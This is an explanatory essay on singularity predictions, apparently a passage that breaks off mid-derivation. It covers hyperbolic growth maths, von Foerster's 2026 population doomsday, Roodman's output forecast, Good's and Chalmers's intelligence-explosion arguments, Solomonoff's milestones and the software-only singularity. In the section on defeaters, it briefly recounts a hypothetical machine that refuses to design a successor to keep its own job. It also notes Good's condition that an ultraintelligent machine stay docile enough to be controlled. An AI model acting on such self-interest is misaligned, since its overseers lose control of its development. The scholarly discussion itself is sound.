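# The Software Singularity: Its Precedents, and How It Differs from Earlier Singularity Predictions

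## What a singularity claim says, and what the word software adds

A software singularity is a hypothetical runaway acceleration in AI development. AI systems would take over the research that improves AI, each generation would make the next arrive sooner, and the gains would come from better algorithms and training methods, without more or faster computers. The idea is a recent variant of the technological singularity, a supposed point at which technical progress becomes so fast, or so driven by minds more capable than ours, that earlier patterns of history stop applying. People have predicted such a point since the middle of the twentieth century, often for a particular year, and have meant quite different things by it.

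Histories of the idea usually start with an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which Ulam (1958) wrote for his friend and fellow mathematician. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

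Ulam reports nothing more about the remark, and he dates neither the conversation nor the singularity. Just before this, he quotes von Neumann word for word on the possibility that humanity might lose its curiosity about science, but he only paraphrases the remark on technology, so it is hard to tell whether the phrase "essential singularity" was von Neumann's or his own. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected. The report may still be accurate, but it is weak evidence for calling von Neumann the father of a theory.

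The remark also does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computing and his unfinished theory of automata elsewhere in the memoir, but does not connect them to the singularity. Later readers did. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), for example, cites Ulam for the statement that von Neumann called an intelligence explosion a singularity. But I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, for the runaway improvement he expected once machines could design better machines.

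### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered at least three separate arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, distinguished them in a short post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He gave each school of thought a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Accelerating change is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's school of thought. It holds that technology helps people make more technology, so change speeds up, and anyone who expects the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much changes. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

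Yudkowsky uses the name "event horizon" for the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's view about the limits of prediction. In this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and the future will differ in kind from the past once technology improves on human intelligence. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can foresee that future at all, just as you could not predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves unless you could play as well as it did.

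For Good and Yudkowsky, the central idea is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence would then surge far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

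As Yudkowsky pointed out, the core claims support each other, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the first smarter-than-human AI. Under Vinge's strong claim, no such description is possible, and under the explosion view, progress would have outpaced Moore's law long before 2099.

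The distinction also determines what kind of forecast one can make. One can extrapolate a smooth curve to a date, but for a chain reaction one can only state the condition that starts it, which is that machines become good enough at research. A limit to prediction does not by itself provide a date or a condition. Ulam's sentence mentions acceleration and something like a horizon, but not a chain reaction.

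Vinge coined the phrase "technological singularity", though Yudkowsky credited him with the word "singularity" itself. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes Vinge's 2001 recollection that he first used the phrase on a panel in 1982. In *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, the blogger Socrates (2012) traces its first appearance in print to the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. Confusion about what "singularity" meant continued after the 2007 effort to sort out its meanings. Muehlhauser (2012) began a chapter on machine intelligence by explaining what it was not claiming, because readers associated the word with several ideas it would not defend.

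### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics a singularity of the relevant kind is a place where a curve goes to infinity. The simplest equation that can produce one is

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is whatever is growing, dx/dt is how fast it grows, k is a positive constant, and p sets how strongly that speed depends on the current level of x.

With p = 1, speed is proportional to size. Growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k, and x is finite at every date. With p below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p above 1, doubling x more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^(p−1). The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, after which x is infinite. Mathematicians call this curve a hyperbola and its end point a finite-time singularity. Starting from a level x₀, the singularity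 arrives after 1/((p−1)·k·x₀^(p−1)) units of time.

Suppose x starts at 1 and the first doubling takes ten years in both cases:

| Level of x | Years needed, p = 1 | Years needed, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| infinite | never | 20 |

In year 10, the two would be at the same level. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to p. If the first doubling still takes ten years, the singularity is about 149 years away when p = 1.1 and more than 1,400 years away when p = 1.01. There is no singularity when p is exactly 1.

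In this equation, growth that outruns every exponential ends in a singularity, but the equation is a special case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the counterexample dx/dt = x·log(x), whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. It overtakes any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord also imagines an intelligence measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, there would be no singularity, even though the first few months look like the start of a hyperbola. A few accelerating readings therefore cannot establish whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on the whole course of the curve.

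Ord's second point is that AI improves in rounds, whereas the equation treats growth as continuous. Developers train a model, use it in research, then train its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite gain, so the curve never becomes vertical, however large the gains are. A true singularity requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, as rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would fit into a single year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

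Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) defined a singularity strictly, as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time", and added that the laws of physics will likely prevent one. He reserved "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level, which needs no infinity. Ord notes that even Kurzweil preferred a doubly exponential curve, because he thought a finite world could hardly contain infinite knowledge. Defenders of hyperbolic models claim that the curve could fit for a while, perhaps across a very wide range of capability, before growth runs into some limit.

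It also matters which quantity is supposed to go to infinity. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That average can become infinite without anything strange happening, since it only means that the system has reached 100% accuracy on the tasks in question. The system might still be unable to do many other things.

### Hardware, software and compute

Hardware is the chips and the machines built from them, which can be measured by speed, number and price. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI. A developer gets more of it by spending more on chips or using better ones. Software is everything else in an AI system. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson count as software the neural network's structure, its training algorithm,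 the methods for obtaining good data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it, for example, use a web browser or work with other models.

Better software lets developers do more with the same compute. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. A similar gain might otherwise have required 44 times as many chips. Developers can use such a gain to train an equally good system with less compute, or to train a larger and more capable one with the same compute, so more efficient software tends to lead to more capable systems.

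In a feedback loop through hardware, AI systems design a faster chip or a better way of making chips. Somebody then has to build or refit a factory, produce the chips and install them in a data centre before AI systems can run faster or in greater numbers and work on the next design. Hutter imagines virtual minds drawing up the blueprints at an accelerating pace, but even in his account real machines in factories do the manufacturing. He separates an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. Both require people or robots to rearrange physical material.

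In the software loop, AI systems find a better training method, the developer uses it to train a successor on computers it already has, and the successor looks for the next improvement. None of these steps requires new hardware. In Ord's examples, the loop takes decades when the improvement is a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips. It takes months for better pretraining, the long first phase in making a language model, and can take seconds for a better scaffold. The shortest loops are not the most powerful, though. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements if the model inside never changed.

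The software version avoids the old objection that nobody could build better chips fast enough to sustain an explosion, but AI progress would still depend on hardware. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson treat these as the two major obstacles to their scenario and argue that plausible workarounds exist. The dispute therefore shifts from chip production to how much algorithms can still improve and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

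### "Software-limited" and "software-only"

The terms "software-limited singularity" and "software-only singularity" look like synonyms but mean nearly opposite things. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used the first in an October 2010 talk, "Implications of a Software-limited Singularity". Sandberg (2010) explained a day later, in *Why early singularities are softer*, that the limit was a shortage of ideas. Chips keep getting better and cheaper, but the singularity has to wait until researchers work out the software for an AI. In a software-only singularity, as the idea stood by 2025, software drives the acceleration while the hardware stays the same.

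The origin of "software-only singularity" is uncertain. The phrase can be traced to 2023 but may have circulated earlier. Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, studies how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson announced a draft on 23 January, and the finished version is dated 27 June. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman, a software engineer who posts as snewman, quotes the study's contrast between a "software only singularity", in which doublings get faster on a fixed amount of computing power, and a "software fizzle", in which they get slower. Which one happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The threshold for r is 1, as it is for p, but the two are different quantities. Davidson also used a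 narrower term, "efficiency-only singularity", for the case where AI of a fixed ability merely gets cheaper and cheaper to run.

In 2025 Eth and Davidson used "software intelligence explosion" for much the same scenario. Greenblatt and Mallen use "software-only singularity" for faster-than-exponential growth that comes only from AI systems adding labour to software research while the compute input stays fixed. Their definition doesn't require growth to reach infinity in finite time. In 2023 Davidson had described software "theoretically going to infinity in finite time", though he added that returns would worsen before that happened. The two definitions cover the same cases in the equation with x^p but not in Ord's more general setting, where a claim about a software-only singularity could be right in Greenblatt and Mallen's sense and wrong in Davidson's.

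### Checking a forecast

A singularity forecast can be tested if it states what will happen, by when, and through which mechanism. Ulam's sentence gives only a vague version of the first, so it can't usefully be judged right or wrong. A forecast with a date can't be called a failure until that date has passed, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 is still nineteen years away. The mechanism matters because a forecast can get the date right by accident. If someone predicts human-level AI for a certain year because chips will be cheap by then, and it arrives that year because of an unforeseen algorithm, the forecaster had the right year but the wrong explanation.

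Many software forecasts are conditional, which makes them harder to test by date. Eth and Davidson argue that the first systems able to automate AI research completely could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on fixed computing power. They don't predict when those first systems will arrive, saying only that many researchers expect them within years or decades. Their claim therefore has no deadline to miss, but it would be weakened if AI systems took over all of the research, the stock of chips stayed the same, and each doubling of software efficiency took longer than the last.

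## Von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and Heinz von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Although the paper is about people rather than machines, it shows how a singularity forecast can go wrong, because it contains a feedback loop, a curve fitted to data and a date that has now passed.

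### The fitted curve

Biologists usually assumed that a population's growth slows as it gets more crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle behave this way. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that humans might do the opposite, because people can communicate and form "coalitions". With enough communication, a population resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population plays better. The authors therefore let the growth rate (births minus deaths, per person) rise with the number of people N, in proportion to N^(1/k). The solution is a hyperbola:

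N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the year, t₀ is "doomsday", and K and k are constants. A search of the literature gave the authors 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and they dropped any that seemed to be copied from another. A least-squares fit then gave

N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the exponent p in the growth equation of the previous section is about 2.01, and each doubling takes roughly half of the time remaining before doomsday.

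David Roodman, an economist who later worked on the same problem, is not sure how von Foerster and his coauthors did this fit in the age of the slide rule. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he suspects that they first settled on the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other two numbers to it.

Von Foerster and his co-authors tested their date by asking what earlier rulers could have calculated from the evidence available to them. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They considered their own estimate much more reliable because it extrapolated only 4% in time beyond their last observation. But over that period their curve rises from under three billion people to infinity, so nearly all of the predicted growth lay outside the data.

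Von Foerster and his colleagues also extended the curve backwards and found that the first human being would have lived about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers then put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, but they did not look for a similar limit in the future.

### How seriously the authors meant it

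The exact day was a joke. It was a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for birth control. Von Foerster's paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. Doing so in 1960 would have required cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

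When critics wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", von Foerster and his two co-authors defended the mathematics, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and textbooks went on citing the equation at face value into the 1980s. A bibliography kept by Stuart Umpleby lists a further reply by the three from 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction between projections and forecasts matters here because the original claim was conditional.

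The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, examined von Foerster's papers and still found his intent hard to determine. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. He even wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that it was a joke. He probably meant the day as a joke and the infinity as a way of showing that growth could not continue as it was, but meant the acceleration seriously. His case for a peoplo-stat would have been much weaker without the acceleration.

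### How the curve compared with the population

The table compares the curve with rounded population figures. The last column is the yearly growth rate that the curve implies, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
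| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |

For a generation the forecast looked too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) covers a retrospective in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who points out that the hyperbola did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The population did not begin to fall behind the curve until around 1993.

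The growth rate had started falling much earlier. By the figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. From about 1980, the curve implied a growth rate above that peak. Because the population had risen above the curve, comparing only the number of people with the curve would have shown nothing wrong for about 25 years after the acceleration ended. Doubling times would have shown the slowdown much sooner.

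When the date arrived, UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported that humanity still existed. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion. Demographers in dozens of countries were worried about too few births. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). The birth rate had fallen to slightly under half its 1960 level, the cut von Foerster had asked for, without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

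The paper's margin of error runs until the middle of 2032, but the forecast is wrong even with that allowance. If doomsday moved to the end of that range and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would still give about 33 billion people in November 2026.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's explanation, coalitions, was rather vague. Economists later offered a more definite mechanism, which Roodman traces through several papers. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit everybody. In 1988, Ronald Lee combined this argument with Malthus's idea that population grows when there is more to live on. Michael Kremer adapted Lee's model in 1993 and tested it against population estimates going back a million years.

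In a simplified version of Kremer's model, output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. The loop then has three steps:

1. People multiply until output per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore supports more people at the same standard of living, and N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
2. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to N.
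3. Since N depends on A, population also grows at a rate proportional to N. This gives dN/dt = c·N², where c is a constant.

The last equation has p = 2, almost exactly the value the 1960 paper found in the data. This gives a sensible explanation of why population might have followed the curve, so the fit was more than a numerical coincidence. But the same kinds of feedback do not guarantee a singularity. In Lee's version they produce an exponential of an exponential, which stays finite.

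The first step failed because people in richer societies had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output then raised living standards and no longer made the population grow faster. Ideas could still spread as before, and there were more people than ever to come up with them.

Even without this change, the hyperbola could not have lasted. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survive, further falls in child mortality can add little growth, and biology limits how many children a woman can have. By January 2026, the curve implied that the population would double in a little over five months, less time than a pregnancy takes.

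Tom Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the idea loop and the demographic transition together explain why growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years and why income per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate over the last 150. If he is right, the curve's good fit before 1960 was evidence that the loop had been operating, but the population series contained no information about whether parents would keep responding to prosperity in the same way. Birchenall similarly criticises von Foerster for treating temporary demographic conditions as permanent laws.

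### Later dates from the same curve

Other researchers have since refitted the hyperbola, and the date has moved. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) found that population and economic data both gave a date of 2052, give or take ten years. They expected growth to enter a new regime then rather than become infinite.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) plotted one divided by the population, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a different, slower curve, so the 1960 paper's claim that one law covered two millennia was wrong. The line would reach zero in 2030 if extended, but the data have deviated from it since 2000.

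Yakovenko's discussion of the earlier fits also shows that the data determine the date only loosely. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as singularity years and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a small change in the exponent can compensate for a twenty-year change in the date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) goes further, concluding that statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a singularity date reliably. One of its examples is a singularity in income per head that researchers had placed in 2005. The financial crisis came three years later, but the closeness of the dates is essentially a coincidence.

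Another reassessment, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), defends the 1960 equation as the best description of the first 290 years of the industrial era, but finds a crossover to a different pattern in the last six decades. Yakovenko goes further and forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity. His formula fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but the 2026 population of about 8.3 billion is already above his peak, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The 1960 equation also fit earlier data well before population departed from it, so a good fit is not much reason to trust the new curve.

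### Roodman's forecast for world output

Economic output might be a better place than population to look for the loop, since a richer society can pay for more research even if its families are small. Output also accelerated more steeply. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a hyperbola in which output depends on the square of the time remaining.

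Roodman's 2020 study used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. He adapted a model from the mathematics of finance instead of fitting a smooth curve. In this model, random shocks affect everything that follows, so a plague or an early invention of the wheel could shift economic takeoff by centuries. He could therefore estimate a probability for each possible date, and he hoped the model would make an infinite future possible rather than certain.

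Starting from the 2019 level, the model gives a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. It puts the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That implausibly small figure holds only within the best-fit model, because it accounts for the randomness of history but not for doubt about whether the equation is right.

His own checks support such doubt. Most of the historical series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, a very close fit. But when he refitted the model to only the data before each point and used it to predict that point, the actual values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were low. A correct model's misses would not cluster like this. The smooth version of his equation, with the explosion set at 2047, implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but output had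 doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. Innovations take time to spread, and when the model includes this delay, output becomes very large but stays finite. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He takes the predicted infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and might grow or shrink sharply. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another great acceleration. The technical paper reappeared as a preprint in 2026 with the same median year.

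The range around 2047 runs from 2031 to 2063, so the forecast has not failed. But it depends on an intact growth loop, and higher output stopped leading to more people long ago. AI could in principle restore the loop, because a richer economy could build and run more artificial researchers even if people had few children. However, a growth series that begins in 10,000 BCE cannot show when machines will be able to do research.

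## Good and Solomonoff: machines that design machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, started his case for an intelligence explosion from a machine that can already do research. The case takes up a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper mostly about how brains store and recall meaning.

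### Good's argument, step by step

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

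Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often omit this condition.

Step 3 is nearly true by definition. If people designed the first such machine, and it designs better than they do, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But the definition compares the machine with a single person, and Good expected many people to contribute to the first one, so the machine could be a better designer than anyone alive and still not match the team that built it.

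Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three steps alone, because they leave open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to make. But Good's idea of an explosion was fairly modest. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), which contains an earlier version of the argument, uses "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever made, and such progress need not be infinite.

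Good also had to explain how anyone would reach step 1. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In 1962 he had thought that the main difficulty was reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine like a human baby to cost many times more than the lizard, but one like the baby Newton to cost only slightly more than the ordinary baby. People could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good offered no evidence for these cost ratios. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain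 with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, but he thought this unlikely.

### The date and the machine he expected

In 1962, Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected one within a few decades. He didn't get any of these dates by fitting a curve, and he described the conclusions of the 1965 paper as mainly his own opinions.

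Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Electronic parts might run a million times faster than neurons, but the neurons all work at once, which no computer of the time came close to doing. He therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be "ultraparallel", with a very large artificial neural net whose units might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. It would learn from reward and punishment, as a child does, and handle ordinary language with ease. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of a whole brain. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, which was a thousandth of one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world.

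No such machine existed when the century ended. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Neural networks were small and did narrow jobs such as reading handwritten cheques. Good had been sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but the first commercial processors to run at that speed went on sale in 2000. Governments did spend the kind of sums he had in mind on computers. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) mentions a $94 million machine, capable of three trillion operations a second, that the United States had ordered for work on nuclear weapons.

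Good gave his forecast slightly better than even odds, so its failure doesn't show that it was unreasonable. His picture of the hardware has held up better than his date, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, and developers train them partly by reinforcement. The missed date is weak evidence about step 4, because nobody had built the machine in step 1 by then.

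### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to choose a premise to reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

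1. There will be AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, which means within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds "absent defeaters", that is, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain. He supports the second by pointing out that developers can usually improve a method that works. Brain emulation is an exception, since a more faithful copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one, but he expects emulations to help people find a method they can improve.

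Chalmers's third premise comes from Good. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each system then creates a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If δ is a ratio and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, a finite number of steps will be enough to reach AI++.

The series continues only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer must be able to design one that is 10% more intelligent again. In Chalmers's example of how this could fail, a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares his example with a constant gain and with a gain that shrinks more slowly (10%, then a half, a third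 and a quarter of that).

| Generation | Constant 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

With a constant gain, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gain halves each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the start, however many generations follow. In the last column, intelligence has no upper limit, but it would take around 6×10¹⁹ generations to increase a hundredfold. Diminishing gains can therefore rule out an explosion in practice even when intelligence can grow without limit.

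The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that intelligence would approach a limit if its increases shrank exponentially. Chalmers (2012) replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument stipulates a minimum gain of δ at every step, which rules out such a series. This answers the logical objection, but Chalmers accepted that one can still doubt whether real machines would keep up the minimum gain. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

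His own argument for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. I find this rather weak evidence, because it rests on a single comparison, Turing also had the work of earlier mathematicians to build on, and the example doesn't involve a designer whose product goes on to design something better.

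Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains limit what pupils can learn. AI design may differ from teaching in both respects, but the form of Good's argument can't show that it does.

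Chalmers shows that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself and other capacities people care about rise along with it. This version is closer to the later idea of a software explosion, in which the capacity that matters is skill at AI research.

### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers separates defeaters from two other kinds of obstacle. The first is that there may be no capacity that amplifies itself, because humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, because they can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, or because returns diminish. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the limit, and considers diminishing returns the most serious of the three objections. The second is that programming ability might explode without much improvement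 in other abilities, such as solving scientific or social problems. He replies that better designers should at least become better at creating systems with those abilities.

Defeaters proper leave the capacity intact but stop anyone from using it. Some are situational, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of resources. Chalmers can't rule out disasters, and he notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or another resource. He expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+, and these systems might also find new sources.

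Other defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it, though Chalmers doubts that they could do so indefinitely. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors. Good had considered a science-fiction machine that refused to design a better one because it would lose its own job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI+ system that wanted successors would be enough. He thinks this may be right if that system came first, but otherwise existing AI+ systems might keep it under control. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but does not think it obvious that there will be any.

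Chalmers argues that even if returns do diminish, a limited gain in intelligence, combined with much greater speed or many more machines, could still have some of the effects of an explosion. Ray Solomonoff had already worked out a quantitative version of this argument in 1985.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff took part in the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, which researchers often treat as the start of AI, and later founded a mathematical theory of prediction. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists that meeting as the first of seven milestones.

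| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
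| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in the fields the machine is designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A capacity many times that of the community | See below |

Solomonoff considered B the critical bottleneck. His more likely range for reaching it ended in 2010, but his full range runs to 2035. It is hard to say whether anyone has reached B, because he gave no test for what counts as a general theory. He allowed that a large collection of expert systems, programs built from specialists' knowledge, might produce something superficially like E without a general theory.

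Getting from E to F mostly requires buying more machines. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but its owners could cheaply copy its memory into each additional machine. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them.

### The infinity point

In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. He assumed that the price of computing would keep halving every four years, which would bring the total down to about $100 million in 2025. He also assumed that from then on someone would spend $10 million a year on artificial computer scientists.

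The two variables in Solomonoff's equations are c, the size of the computer science community (people and machines together), and x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the starting date.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, R is yearly spending, measured as a fraction of the cost of an artificial community at the starting date. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. A is 0.1733, so x doubles every four years while c stays at 1. If the community doubles in size, the doubling time falls to two years.

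Dividing the first equation by the second gives A·c·dc = R·dx. Integrating that from the starting values and substituting the result for x produces a single equation for the community:

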